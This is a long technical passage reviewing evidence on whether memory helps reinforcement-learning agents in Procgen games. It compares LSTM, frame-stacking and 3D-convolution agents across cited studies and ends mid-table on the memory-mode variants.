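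On 55 Atari games, the same method raised the interquartile mean by 35.6%, which shows that this recurrent agent can learn to use its extra input. A general failure to train the LSTM is therefore a less convincing explanation for the small overall effect in Procgen. The settings may still have suited Atari better, since Clark and colleagues tested their main design choices there.

The gain in CoinRun may come from recovering the player's hidden velocity. A stack of a few frames could also provide that velocity, so the gain does not show that CoinRun requires a long memory. Performance also improved in Heist, which is harder to explain because a single frame of that game shows nearly everything relevant.

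The Heist results suggest that RISE helps for reasons largely unrelated to hidden information. RISE adds parameters and a network trained on photographs, either of which could improve the agent's play. On five Atari games, Clark and colleagues replaced the pretrained network with a shrunken copy of the image. RISE still outperformed plain BTR, though by less than with pretrained features. The pretrained network therefore can't account for the whole benefit on Atari, but they did not separate the effects in Heist. A control with the same extra network but only the current observation would show how much past observations contribute.

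Researchers have also tested newer recurrent architectures on Procgen, but not always against a memoryless control. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, train three kinds of recurrent network on games that include CoinRun, Heist and Jumper. One is Mamba, a recent design for processing long sequences. The experiments vary the task, the training method and the type of recurrent network, but every agent has memory. The agents also play several episodes of the same task in a row and keep their internal state between them, so they can use what they learned on the first attempt in the second. This is impossible when each episode brings a new level. The results describe how recurrent agents behave, but do not show whether memory raises scores on standard levels.

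### How close "comparable" is

With few training runs, two agents can look alike even if one is noticeably better. Suppose Cobbe and colleagues used three seeds per agent, as they did when they compared image networks. If scores are normally distributed across runs and both agents vary equally, their averages must differ by more than about 2.3 standard deviations before a 95% confidence interval excludes zero. If runs varied as much as they did in the original CoinRun, the smallest detectable difference would be 2.4 percentage points with 500 training levels or 5.1 with 1,000. On Procgen's normalized scale for CoinRun, these are about 0.05 and 0.10.

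An average over sixteen games is more precise because chance variations partly cancel. If every game varied as much as CoinRun did with 1,000 levels, the smallest detectable difference in the average would be about 0.02. But real differences can cancel too. If an LSTM gained 0.12 in Jumper and lost 0.06 in each of Leaper and Ninja, the average would not change. Similar averages can therefore support the claim that memory adds little over the suite as a whole, but they provide almost no evidence about a particular game.

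More seeds would not correct for unequal tuning. Cobbe and colleagues' own experiments with Rainbow, an older algorithm on which BTR builds, show that tuning matters. With default settings, Rainbow agents struggled to learn anything beyond trivial behaviour in Procgen. Cobbe and colleagues then had eight parallel copies of the agent collect experience and averaged their gradients. Performance improved greatly, and Rainbow significantly outperformed PPO in several games. They report no similar search for settings that suit the LSTM. Their PPO settings work for an agent without memory, and the LSTM agents may have used the same ones.

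The design of the recurrent layer can matter just as much. On a navigation task in a 3D game outside Procgen, Irie and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM and their simplified version with the same algorithm, backpropagating gradients through 50 steps in both cases. The ordinary LSTM scored 17.2 ± 3.0 and the simplified one 44.5 ± 1.5. A feedforward agent that scored 30 would have looked better than recurrent agents if compared with the ordinary LSTM and worse if compared with the simplified one, although the task's need for memory was the same.

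Settings chosen for the feedforward agent tend to make the LSTM agent's shortfall in the earlier formula, L_H, larger than the feedforward agent's, L_O. In that case, equal scores imply that M is greater than zero, but the scores alone give no upper limit on it. The comparison by Clark and colleagues may instead overstate M, because the recurrent agent receives an additional network as well as a memory.

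Both comparisons nevertheless found little overall difference. If memory helped a lot in most of the games, the agents with RISE should have done better across the suite, as they did on Atari. Memory could still help a lot in a few games, which would be consistent with both results, and CoinRun, Chaser and Jumper are the most likely candidates.

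## Frame stacking with convolutions over time

When Cobbe and colleagues gave their PPO agent four stacked frames, its scores barely changed. *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) reports a much larger gain from a longer stack and a different kind of network. The best agent takes the last 16 frames as input and averages a normalized return of 0.64 on the full range of levels, while the single-frame agent it builds on averages 0.42. The optimality gap, which is the average distance below a perfect score of 1, falls from 0.58 to 0.36. With five seeds on each of the sixteen games, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

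Jesson and Jiang argue that many Procgen games are partially observable, so an agent has to combine information from several frames. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), however, leaves out frame stacking because "Procgen environments are fully observable". This claim is wrong under the strict definition, because fourteen of the games hide some form of motion. But the gain from 0.42 to 0.64 does not show how much leaving out frame stacking matters, because the best agent also has wider layers and different training settings.

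### Colour channels and a time axis

Stacking eight frames along the colour channels gives one image with 24 channels, and each filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum over all 24:

y(c, i, j) = Σ over t, k, p, q of w(c, t, k, p, q) · x(t, k, i+p, j+q)

Here x is the input, t is the frame, k is the colour channel, and i and j are the position in the image. The offsets p and q run from −1 to 1, so the filter covers 3 × 3 pixels. The output y has one value for each filter c at each position, with no separate values for each frame.

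A 3D convolution slides the filter over time as well as over the picture:

y(c, t, i, j) = Σ over s, k, p, q of w(c, s, k, p, q) · x(t+s, k, i+p, j+q)

If s also runs from −1 to 1, the filter covers three neighbouring frames. The output keeps its time index t, and the same weights apply at every t, so a filter that has learned to respond to a shot moving left between the second and third frames will respond to the same motion between the seventh and eighth.

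If a shot moves four pixels per frame, a 3 × 3 filter in the first layer can detect it at a given position in only one of the eight frames, so the network can measure its speed only in later layers, whose filters cover more of the picture. With stacked channels and the standard 16 filters, the first layer has to compress the information later layers need from all eight frames into 16 numbers per pixel, whereas with a 3D convolution it can pass on 16 numbers per pixel for each frame.

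The table compares the shapes for a network of standard width. Shapes are written as channels × height × width for the 2D network and channels × time × height × width for the 3D network. The 2D sizes follow from the layer-by-layer listing in *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025). The 3D column assumes that filters span three frames and that pooling halves time as well as height and width, because Jesson and Jiang's paper specifies neither.

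| Stage | One frame, 2D | Eight frames as channels, 2D | Eight frames, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 × 64 × 64 | 24 × 64 × 64 | 3 × 8 × 64 × 64 |
| First convolution | 16 × 64 × 64 | 16 × 64 × 64 | 16 × 8 × 64 × 64 |
| End of block 1 | 16 × 32 × 32 | 16 × 32 × 32 | 16 × 4 × 32 × 32 |
| End of block 2 | 32 × 16 × 16 | 32 × 16 × 16 | 32 × 2 × 16 × 16 |
| End of block 3 | 32 × 8 × 8 | 32 × 8 × 8 | 32 × 1 × 8 × 8 |
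| Parameters in the whole network | 626,256 | 629,280 | 820,656 |

Stacking frames as channels adds about 0.5% more parameters. The 3D network has 31% more parameters than the single-frame network, because each filter has three times as many weights. If its pooling did not shorten the time axis, the last block would produce 32 × 8 × 8 × 8 values and the network would need about 4.5 million parameters. An agent with 3D convolutions therefore has more capacity as well as more history, even with the same number of filters.

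*Reinforcement Learning with Latent Flow* (2021) proposes encoding each frame separately, subtracting each encoding from the next and passing on both the encodings and the differences. According to *Temporal Shift Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the same researchers also tried stacking the encodings without the subtraction, and this did worse than stacking the raw frames. Those experiments were not on Procgen, but they suggest that keeping the frames separate is not enough, and that a network benefits from comparing them early and explicitly, as a 3D convolution does.

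### The missing ablations

Jesson and Jiang start from VSOP, an algorithm that learns only from actions that turned out better than expected. During training, it uses dropout, which switches off a random 7.5% of the network's units. Dropout discourages overfitting and helps the agent explore by making its behaviour vary more where the network is uncertain. All their agents train on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps.

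| Agent | Frames | Convolution | Width | Passes over each batch | Minibatch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSOP | 1 | 2D | Standard | 3 | 2,048 | 0.00045 |
| VSOP-3D | 8 | 3D | Standard | 3 | 2,048 | 0.00045 |
| VSOP-3D+ | 16 | 3D | Double | 1 | 512 | 0.0002 |
| PPO | 1 | 2D | Standard | 3 | 2,048 | 0.0005 |
| PPO-3D | 8 | 3D | Standard | 3 | 2,048 | 0.0005 |

VSOP-3D scored significantly higher than VSOP, and VSOP-3D+ scored higher still. The paper shows VSOP-3D's scores only in charts. VSOP-3D differs from VSOP in both the number of frames and the type of convolution, and no agent stacked frames with 2D convolutions, so these runs don't isolate the effect of stacking.

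VSOP-3D+ differs from VSOP-3D in even more ways. Jesson and Jiang acknowledge that they couldn't test its longer stack and wider layers separately. Memory and running time limits also forced them to change the training settings, so VSOP-3D+ learns from each step of play once instead of three times, which could affect how much it overfits.

Width is the more likely source of this second gain. Two frames are enough to estimate a velocity, and eight cover about half a second of play, so another eight should add little in most games. Wider layers have helped agents with little history. In the 2020 Procgen competition, an entrant called ttom doubled the number of filters in the baseline network from 16, 32 and 32 to 32, 64 and 64. Mohanty and colleagues report that this was the entrant's biggest single improvement.

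The PPO-3D results are the clearest evidence against a simple memory explanation. PPO-3D receives the same eight frames as VSOP-3D and uses the same 3D convolutions, but these changes did not help PPO as they helped VSOP, and PPO-3D scored lower than plain PPO in some games. If single-frame agents were held back by missing motion information, PPO should also have benefited. Jesson and Jiang suggest that PPO explores too little to collect data that a larger network can learn from. Dropout could also explain the difference, since VSOP uses it and PPO does not, and a larger network without dropout can more easily memorize 200 levels. The extra frames may still help under either explanation, but both imply that an agent can receive useful history without improving.

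Training VSOP-3D on eight copies of the current frame would separate the effect of history from that of network capacity. The network would stay the same but receive no information about the past, so any remaining gain over VSOP would have to come from the network.

### Which games gained

If the extra frames help by revealing motion, scores should rise in most of the fourteen games that hide it and stay the same in Maze and Heist. Jesson and Jiang name only three exceptions to the general improvement. Scores stayed level with VSOP's in Jumper and CaveFlyer and fell in Plunder. All three games hide motion, and by implication Maze and Heist are among the thirteen games that improved.

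The results for Jumper and CaveFlyer make sense if the main difficulty in those games is remembering explored passages, because even 16 frames cover only one second. But a single frame of CaveFlyer also doesn't show the speed of the player's ship, and eight frames should have revealed it. The loss in Plunder may have little to do with hidden information. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) report in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* that their single-frame agents had trouble learning Plunder at all.

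Past frames could still have helped in Maze and Heist by letting an imperfect policy break out of a loop, such as stepping back and forth between two cells. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports that single-frame PPO agents trained for 8 million steps averaged 2.88 on unseen Heist levels when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, but only 0.45 when they always took the most probable action. An agent that pressed buttons at random averaged 3.15. Keshari suggests repeated failing behaviour as a plausible cause of the low score but does not isolate it. If past frames helped by breaking such loops, they would be making up for poor play, and the value of memory, M, would remain close to zero.

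Trumpp and colleagues (2026) trained single-frame PPO agents on Procgen rendered at resolutions of up to 112 × 112 pixels, with the same field of view. Their experiments are a useful comparison because they gave the agent a more detailed image without adding any history.

| Games | Longer history, 3D convolutions (Jesson and Jiang) | Higher resolution, one frame (Trumpp and colleagues, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
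| Maze, Heist | Gain | Large gain |
| Dodgeball, StarPilot | Gain | Large gain |
| CoinRun, Chaser | Gain | Small gain |
| Jumper | No gain | Small gain |

Better processing of a single image is enough to raise scores in Maze, Heist, Dodgeball and StarPilot, so VSOP-3D's gains in those games are weak evidence for memory. Better image processing hardly helped in CoinRun and Chaser, where Trumpp and colleagues attribute the difficulty more to dynamics than to perception. Other researchers also found benefits from an LSTM in these two games. The evidence that recent frames supply missing information is therefore strongest in CoinRun and Chaser, although VSOP-3D's extra capacity may account for part of the gain there.

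### Pooling as a control without history

In *Impoola*, Trumpp and colleagues made one change to the standard image network, averaging each of its final feature maps into a single number. In the double-width version of the network, the last block produces 64 maps of 8 × 8 values. The standard network passes all 4,096 values to the next layer, which then holds almost three quarters of the network's parameters. Impoola passes on only the 64 averages, which reduces the total from 1,441,680 parameters to 409,488. The agents still receive one frame at a time.

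The largest Impoola network had 35% fewer parameters than the standard network, but its interquartile mean on unseen easy levels was 17% higher. More capacity therefore can't explain this gain, and neither can memory.

Averaging discards most of the information about where things are, so it may force the agent to learn rules that hold anywhere on the screen. To test this, Trumpp and colleagues shifted all the fish in BigFish by up to eight pixels and measured how much the action probabilities changed. The probabilities changed much less in Impoola than in the standard network. Another variant also reduced each map to a single number, but used learned weights instead of an average. It remained sensitive to position and scored substantially lower than Impoola, although its next layer had the same number of parameters. Impoola's benefit therefore seems to come more from ignoring position than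 from having fewer weights.

Impoola helped most in games where the view is not centred on the player. In CoinRun and Ninja, where it is centred, the standard network did better on easy levels, especially early in training. CoinRun again differs from the games in which better image processing alone raises scores.

In the 2026 experiments, the single-frame agent Impoola reached an interquartile mean of 0.674 at the highest resolution. Trumpp and colleagues say this is about 18% higher than the double-width Impoola's score at the standard 64 × 64 pixels, which implies a score of about 0.57. On the same measure, Jesson and Jiang report 0.43 for VSOP and 0.70 for VSOP-3D+. All these agents trained on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps.

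The best policy that uses only a single standard frame must score at least as high as Impoola, so VSOP scored at least 0.14 below that policy. VSOP-3D+ improved on VSOP by 0.27, so an agent with no history could have achieved at least half of that improvement, whatever actually produced it. The comparison at the higher resolution is harder to interpret, because a sharper image can reveal some of what past frames would. For example, it is hard to see which way the player's fish is facing in BigFish at 64 × 64 pixels.

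These comparisons across papers are approximate. Keshari found from the published code that the test scores for VSOP and VSOP-3D are running averages taken during training, so each score covers several versions of the policy. Trumpp and colleagues instead pause to run 2,500 test episodes. This difference should matter less when comparing VSOP with VSOP-3D, since both use running averages.

Training scores also suggest that generalization is a bigger problem than hidden motion. In the 2026 experiments, single-frame agents reached about 0.9 on their 200 training levels in most configurations, but even the best scored only 0.674 on unseen levels. An agent that recognizes a level can predict what lies off screen and when enemies will appear, but it can't directly tell how fast the player is moving. If missing velocity greatly reduced performance, scores on familiar levels should have suffered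 too. This evidence is limited because an agent that follows a memorized route may always reach the same spot at the same speed, and because the interquartile mean leaves out the worst results.

### Frame stacking in the 2020 competition

The winner of the 2020 Procgen competition stacked frames. The competition had one track with 200 training levels, which tested generalization, and one with unlimited levels, which tested how quickly agents learn. Both scored agents on the sixteen public games and four hidden ones. The table lists the finalists whose descriptions or settings show how they handled past frames.

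| Entrant | Past frames | Generalization: rank (score) | Learning speed: rank (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Stack of 2 | 1 (0.608) | 1 (0.768) |
| MSRL | None | 2 (0.529) | 7 (0.670) |
| ttom | Stack of 2, modified | 4 (0.494) | 9 (0.639) |
| Gamma | Stack of 2 | 5 (0.490) | 3 (0.723) |
| João Schapke | Differences between frames | 8 (0.445) | 2 (0.734) |
| Three Thirds | Stack of 2 | 10 (0.369) | 6 (0.692) |

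Schapke argued that the speed and direction of projectiles and opponents matter for good play. His agent added the weighted differences between successive past frames to a single image, so recent movement stayed visible. Three Thirds stacked two frames instead of using an LSTM. It also showed the agent its total reward so far in the episode, as a simple form of memory.

The top three entries for learning speed all used past frames, but MSRL came second in generalization without them. It used ordinary PPO with careful tuning and a penalty on large weights. These results are consistent with past frames helping less when training levels are scarce, but the entrants also used different algorithms, networks and settings. Mohanty and colleagues report no test in which an entrant removed only the frame stack.

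They report that frame stacking was more effective than recurrent networks, which "slowed the performance too much". Each entry had only two hours of training on one GPU, so an LSTM had to improve the agent's play enough to outweigh its extra computation. A two-frame stack added little computation and contained enough information to estimate velocity.

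## Why recurrent agents can train worse and overfit

An LSTM agent may score no higher than a feedforward agent even where the value of memory, M, is well above zero. Training may never find weights that let the agent store useful facts and act on them, so it scores poorly even on its training levels. Or the agent may learn to use its memory to recognize training levels, which doesn't help on new ones. Both problems increase L_H, the amount by which a trained agent with memory falls short of the best policy with memory. Training on unlimited levels helps to tell the two problems apart, because an agent that almost never sees the same level twice has little to memorize.

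### How PPO trains an LSTM

For a feedforward agent, each step of play is a self-contained training example, so PPO can shuffle the steps. An LSTM's output also depends on its internal state, so the training code must keep the steps in order and supply the right state at the start of each sequence. Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization*, describe how to do this and say that earlier papers had not documented it thoroughly.

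Several copies of the game run for a fixed number of steps. The program cuts each record of play where an episode ends and can cut the episodes into shorter sequences. It pads short sequences with zeros so that all have the same length. The LSTM starts each sequence with the state it had at the end of the previous one, or with a blank state if the episode is new. The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, must then leave out the padding:

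L = Σ over t of mask_t · L_t / Σ over t of mask_t

Here L_t is the loss at step t, and mask_t is 1 for a real step and 0 for padding.

Mistakes in this procedure can be hard to notice. Pleines and colleagues tested their code on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with the velocities hidden. Agents trained without the mask still did fairly well, so a simple test can miss faulty code. Other bugs severely delayed their work. In one, the program passed no state to the LSTM, which then started from zeros, and the gradients exploded. In another, it reshaped the data in the wrong order and scrambled the sequences. A feedforward agent has neither states nor sequences, so bugs like these lower only the recurrent agent's score.

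### Gradients that stop at a segment boundary

The gradient stops at the start of each 256-step segment, although the LSTM's state carries over. Suppose an agent passes a fork in a cave at step 250, and its reward at step 270 depends on remembering which way it went. Training on the second segment can change how the LSTM uses that memory, but not how it stored it. The LSTM can still learn to store it from other episodes in which the fork and the reward fall in the same segment. If the two are always more than 256 steps apart, no gradient connects them. Even then, an LSTM that has learned to retain information for 200 steps may retain it for 400.

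The boundary rarely matters when episodes are short. The CoinRun agents described below averaged 45 to 50 steps per episode, so a 256-step segment covers about five episodes and a boundary interrupts only about one in five.

Gradients can also fade within a segment. In the simplified LSTM that Irie and colleagues use, each unit updates its memory c as follows:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + (1 − f_t) · z_t

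The gate f_t, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much old content is kept, and z_t is the new content. If we ignore the memory's effect on the gate and the new content, the influence of c_t on the memory k steps later is the product of k gate values. With every gate at 0.9, 0.5% of the influence remains after 50 steps. With every gate at 0.99, 61% remains after 50 steps and about 8% after 256. Early in training, the gates may be so low that the network receives little signal to raise them.

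When Irie and colleagues trained agents on Chaser, exact gradients, which reach back to the start of the episode, beat truncated gradients when segments were 5 steps long but not when they were 50. They used exact gradients only for the recurrent layer, because computing them for the image network would take too much memory and time.

If 50 steps are enough in Chaser, the 256 steps in Procgen's default PPO settings should be ample, so truncation is unlikely to be why an LSTM trained with those settings does badly in that game. Irie and colleagues found larger effects in two memory tasks from DMLab, a set of 3D games. Episodes average about 100 steps in the object-selection task and about 1,000 in Watermaze. The agents for these tasks used a pretrained, frozen image network.

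| Task | Segment length | Ordinary LSTM, truncated gradients | Simplified LSTM, truncated gradients | Simplified LSTM, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object selection | 10 | 9.3 | 54.5 | 61.8 |
| Object selection | 50 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 62.0 |
| Object selection | 100 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| Watermaze | 10 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 40.2 |
| Watermaze | 50 | 17.2 | 44.5 | 52.3 |
| Watermaze | 100 | 37.6 | 45.6 | 54.8 |

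In object selection, an ordinary LSTM scored 9.3 with segments of 10 steps and 61.6 with segments of 50. A researcher who tried only the shorter length might wrongly conclude that memory was useless for the task. In Watermaze, even segments of 100 steps left a gap between truncated and exact gradients.

Recurrent agents can score about as well as feedforward ones where memory is unnecessary. In a third DMLab task, which mostly requires reacting to what is on the screen, the feedforward agent scored 26.6 ± 1.1. The recurrent agents scored 26.1 ± 0.4 with truncated gradients and 26.1 ± 0.9 with exact ones.

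### Stale states and correlated minibatches

PPO uses each batch of play for several updates. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues split each batch into eight minibatches and pass over it three times, which gives 24 updates. If the program stores the LSTM's states during play, those states come from the weights before the first update. By the last update, the weights have changed 23 times and the current network would produce different states from the same history, so researchers call the stored states stale.

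As a remedy, Pleines and colleagues tried recomputing the states with the current weights between passes. They also recomputed the advantages, PPO's estimates of how much better each action turned out than expected. Doing this every other pass improved results only slightly on their two test tasks, and they judged that the gain probably didn't justify running the network over all the data again. Ndousse (2020) had found refreshing the states more promising in an earlier experiment with PPO.

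Stale recurrent states may matter more for agents that learn from old, stored play. One such agent, R2D2, runs the current network over the first part of each stored sequence to produce a fresh state, then trains only on the rest. PPO discards its data after a few passes, so its stored states have less time to go out of date. Pleines and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for their result, though they tested only two tasks, with five agents per setting.

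Keeping steps in order also makes each minibatch less varied. In the CoinRun paper's settings, each worker process runs 32 copies of the game for 256 steps, which gives 8,192 steps, split into eight minibatches of 1,024. A feedforward agent's minibatch can include steps from all 32 copies. If the program keeps each copy's 256 steps together for an LSTM, a minibatch includes only four copies. Neighbouring frames look alike and usually come from the same level, so the gradient is noisier.

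Running more copies of the game reduces the problem. Cobbe and colleagues ran 96 copies per worker for the LSTM agent in their hardest game, enough for 12 whole segments per minibatch. For future work, Pleines and colleagues suggest starting sequences at random points to break up the correlations. Noisy minibatches could have contributed to the LSTM's instability in Leaper and Ninja, but the Procgen paper doesn't test any explanation.

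### How much the settings matter

Recurrent versions of standard algorithms had a reputation for doing worse than methods designed for partial observability. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) shows that much of this reputation came from weak implementations. Its tuned recurrent agents did at least as well as the specialized methods in 18 of 21 environments. Most of these environments simulated robots with a hidden quantity, such as velocity or friction, and none was a Procgen game.

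One of Ni and colleagues' changes was to give the policy and the value estimate separate recurrent networks. On two simple tasks, agents failed to learn when the two shared a recurrent network. Their gradients differed greatly in size, and those from the value estimate may have overwhelmed those from the policy. Procgen's LSTM agent also computes both outputs from one LSTM, but the finding may not apply to it, because Ni and colleagues tested agents that learn from stored experience, and Pleines and colleagues trained PPO successfully with a shared recurrent layer on some memory tasks.

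The table shows how much a single change could raise a recurrent agent's score. Ni and colleagues chose the environments where each change made the largest difference, so typical effects are smaller. TD3 and SAC are standard algorithms for controlling simulated robots.

| Change | Environment | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add past rewards to the input | Walker, velocities hidden | 981.6 | 1,345.0 |
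| Replace TD3 with SAC | Ant, velocities hidden | 310.7 | 2,123.5 |
| Shorten training sequences from 64 steps to 5 | Walker, positions hidden | 121.4 | 264.3 |
| Lengthen training sequences from 64 steps to 400 | Cheetah, task hidden | −85.2 | −74.6 |

Shorter sequences helped in one environment and longer ones in another. Using a GRU, a simpler recurrent network, instead of an LSTM usually made little difference.

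Ni and colleagues also trained agents that could see the hidden quantities, but these agents often scored lower than the recurrent ones. Ni and colleagues attribute the lower scores to reusing settings they had tuned for the recurrent agents. In Procgen, the default PPO settings suit an agent without memory, so comparisons are probably biased against recurrent agents.

### Recognizing a training level from its history

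Even a well-trained LSTM can do badly on new levels if it has learned to identify the training levels. Because play within a level is deterministic, an agent that has identified the level can follow a memorized route. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) treats the identity of the training level as a hidden variable that the agent can infer.

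The agent could identify a level from its appearance, such as CoinRun's background theme, or from events. For example, only one training level might have two enemies before the first platform. Once both enemies are off the screen, the agent needs memory to use this clue. Under partial observability, memory can therefore both help the agent and let it overfit, because the same history that reveals the player's velocity can also reveal the level.

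Remembering a few sections of a level can be enough to identify it among the training levels. Suppose each section takes one of four forms with equal probability, and the screen shows two sections at a time. With 500 training levels, an average of about 31 others match the two visible sections (499 / 4²). If the agent remembers six sections, the average falls to about 0.12 (499 / 4⁶), so it usually knows which level it is in. With 16,000 training levels, about four others still match after six sections, so the agent takes longer to recognize the level and memorized routes are less useful.

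Bertran and colleagues define a training level as a function that turns a sequence of actions into a fixed sequence of states, observations and rewards. For a set I of training levels, the probability of the next state s′ and reward r after history H and action a is

P(s′, r | H, a, I) = Σ over i in I of P(i | H, I) · 1[level i produces s′ and r]

The last factor is 1 if the level produces that result and 0 otherwise. All the randomness comes from not knowing the level. The full game has the Markov property, but with a finite set of levels, earlier events help predict the next state because they rule out some of the levels.

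They prove four results:

- Averaged over all the training sets that the generator could produce, the transition probabilities match those of the full game.
- The same holds for the expected return of a fixed policy. Scores become misleading only when training picks a policy to suit the particular levels.
- A policy that uses the probabilities of each training level and position within it can achieve the highest possible training return. A policy that uses only the probabilities of the game's hidden state may score lower on those levels, but it can achieve the highest possible return in the full game.
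- The expected difference between a policy's value on its training levels and its value in the full game is at most √(2C² · MI / n). Here n is the number of training levels, C is twice the largest possible size of the value, and MI is the mutual information between the training set and the policy, a measure of how much the policy reveals about its levels.

The third result is about the best possible policies. It doesn't prove that a trained LSTM will learn to identify levels, or that doing so will greatly reduce its performance on new ones. The fourth result guarantees a small difference only when MI is low. If C is 1 and training uses 500 levels, MI must be at most 2.5 nats, or about 3.6 bits, to guarantee a difference of at most 0.1.

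Bertran and colleagues illustrate the third result with a slot machine that has several arms and always looks the same. Each level fixes the outcome of every possible sequence of pulls. Suppose there are ten arms, one of which pays out 60% of the time and the others 40%. The best general policy always pulls the 60% arm. On a single training level, at least one arm pays out on 99.6% of pulls, so an agent that memorizes a winning sequence wins almost every time. Repeating that sequence on a new level wins about 43% of the time. A feedforward policy can't follow the sequence, because every pull looks the same to it.

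### A test of level recognition in CoinRun

Bertran and colleagues trained agents with a 256-unit LSTM on 500 CoinRun levels for 256 million frames. Based on the reported episode length, each agent played each level roughly 10,000 times. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, so an average score of 9 means the agent reached it in 90% of episodes.

| Agent | 500 training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
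| Baseline LSTM agent | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| With a penalty on large weights | 9.56 | 7.49 |
| With the penalty and random patches over the image | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| With an ensemble of policies | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Trained on unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The agent trained on unlimited levels did best on unseen levels but worst on the 500 training levels, as the third result predicts. On average, it took 4.65 steps longer than the baseline to reach the coin on training levels and 1.51 steps longer on unseen ones. Bertran and colleagues compare the baseline's play to speedrunning, in which a player who has memorized a level takes jumps that would be reckless on a first visit. The timing varied a lot between levels, with standard deviations of 8.39 and 12.49 steps.

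The ensemble makes memorized tricks harder to use. It divides the training levels into ten groups and trains a separate policy for each group on top of a shared LSTM. The agent acts on the average of the ten policies, so it is less likely to take a risky jump that works in only one group. A similar ensemble that let each group's own policy choose the actions during training did worse on unseen levels, so the benefit depends on how the agent collects experience as well as on having ten policies.

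These experiments show that LSTM agents overfit, but without a feedforward control they can't show how much memory contributes. Cobbe and colleagues trained feedforward agents on the original CoinRun for the same length of time, which allows a rough comparison. With 500 training levels, their agent completed 80.3% of unseen levels, and the baseline LSTM agent's score corresponds to 74.7%. With unlimited training levels, the figures were 98.3% and 90.5%. The LSTM agent trailed by 5.6 points with 500 levels and by 7.8 points with unlimited levels, where overfitting could hardly play a part, so weaker training could explain the whole difference. The two research groups also used different algorithms and discount factors, so the difference may have little to do with the LSTM.

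### CoinRun-Platforms and RandomMazes

Cobbe and colleagues also trained LSTM agents in CoinRun-Platforms and RandomMazes, the maze game with the 9 × 9 view. In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered across a large level with moving monsters, and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. Each coin gives a reward of 1, collecting all of them gives another 9, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. In RandomMazes, the agent has 500 steps to find the goal. The agents trained for 2 billion steps in CoinRun-Platforms and 256 million in RandomMazes, with three seeds each.

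| Game | Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on test levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun-Platforms | 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 |
| RandomMazes | 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| RandomMazes | 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
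| RandomMazes | 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| RandomMazes | 256,000 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| RandomMazes | Unlimited | 98.8 | 99.4 |

When trained on 100 levels of CoinRun-Platforms, the agent collected most of the reward on those levels, but almost none of that skill carried over to test levels. With 6,400 training levels, the generalization gap nearly closed, but the agent still scored 4.5 points less on test levels than an agent trained on unlimited levels. It also did worse on its training levels than the agent trained on 100 levels did on its own, so overfitting was no longer its main problem. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger training set includes more easy levels, which teach skills that the agent can use on harder ones.

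Slow training also limited the agents' scores. With unlimited levels, the score in CoinRun-Platforms levelled off near 20 only after about 6 billion steps, three times the length of the main runs. An LSTM agent can therefore learn to explore these levels well, but a comparison after 2 billion steps would underestimate its final score by about 4 points.

The gap in RandomMazes was 24 points with 1,000 training levels and nearly closed only with tens of thousands. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that having to remember and recall past events makes generalization harder, and that other recurrent networks might do better. But neither game had a feedforward control, so the gap can't be attributed to memory. On ordinary CoinRun, a feedforward agent with the older, smaller image network had a similar gap of 23.2 points with 1,000 levels.

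A feedforward agent might also recognize a training maze. If corridors and walls alternate in the usual way, a 9 × 9 view has about 40 places where the generator may or may not have left a wall. Even if only 25 of them varied freely, they could form more than 33 million patterns, while 1,000 mazes of at most 25 × 25 cells contain no more than 625,000 positions. The agent could then identify both the maze and its place in it from a single view.

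Clearing the LSTM's state at random moments on training levels would help measure what memory contributes. If the agent soon returned to its memorized route, the current view would be enough to identify the level. If its score fell towards the test score, the agent would have been relying on its history to identify the level, to keep track of the corridors it had explored, or both. Running the same test on unseen levels would show how much of the fall came from losing track of those corridors.

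## The memory-mode variants

The standard Procgen levels are a poor test of whether an agent can use memory, because memory seems to help little in most of them. Cobbe and colleagues therefore built a second kind of level, called memory mode, for some of the games. They state that agents can reliably solve these levels "only by utilizing memory". If so, a feedforward agent should do much worse than an agent with memory. In later experiments, however, LSTM agents rarely did much better than feedforward ones, and in one game a feedforward agent beat two different agents with memory.

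### Larger levels, cropped views and dead ends

Memory mode makes the levels larger in every game that supports it. The other changes differ by game. In Dodgeball, Heist, Maze and Miner, the standard picture shows the whole level, but in memory mode it shows only a small patch around the player. CaveFlyer and Jumper already hide most of the level, so Cobbe and colleagues instead stopped the level generator from removing paths that do not lead to the goal, as it does in standard levels.

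Cobbe and colleagues do not give the size of the patch or of the larger levels. In *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022) worked out new values for memory mode of Rmin and Rmax, the lowest and highest possible scores. For Rmin, they trained an LSTM agent with its observations masked out.

| Game | Change besides larger levels | What is worth remembering | Rmin and Rmax, hard mode | Rmin and Rmax, memory mode |
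|---|---|---|---|---|
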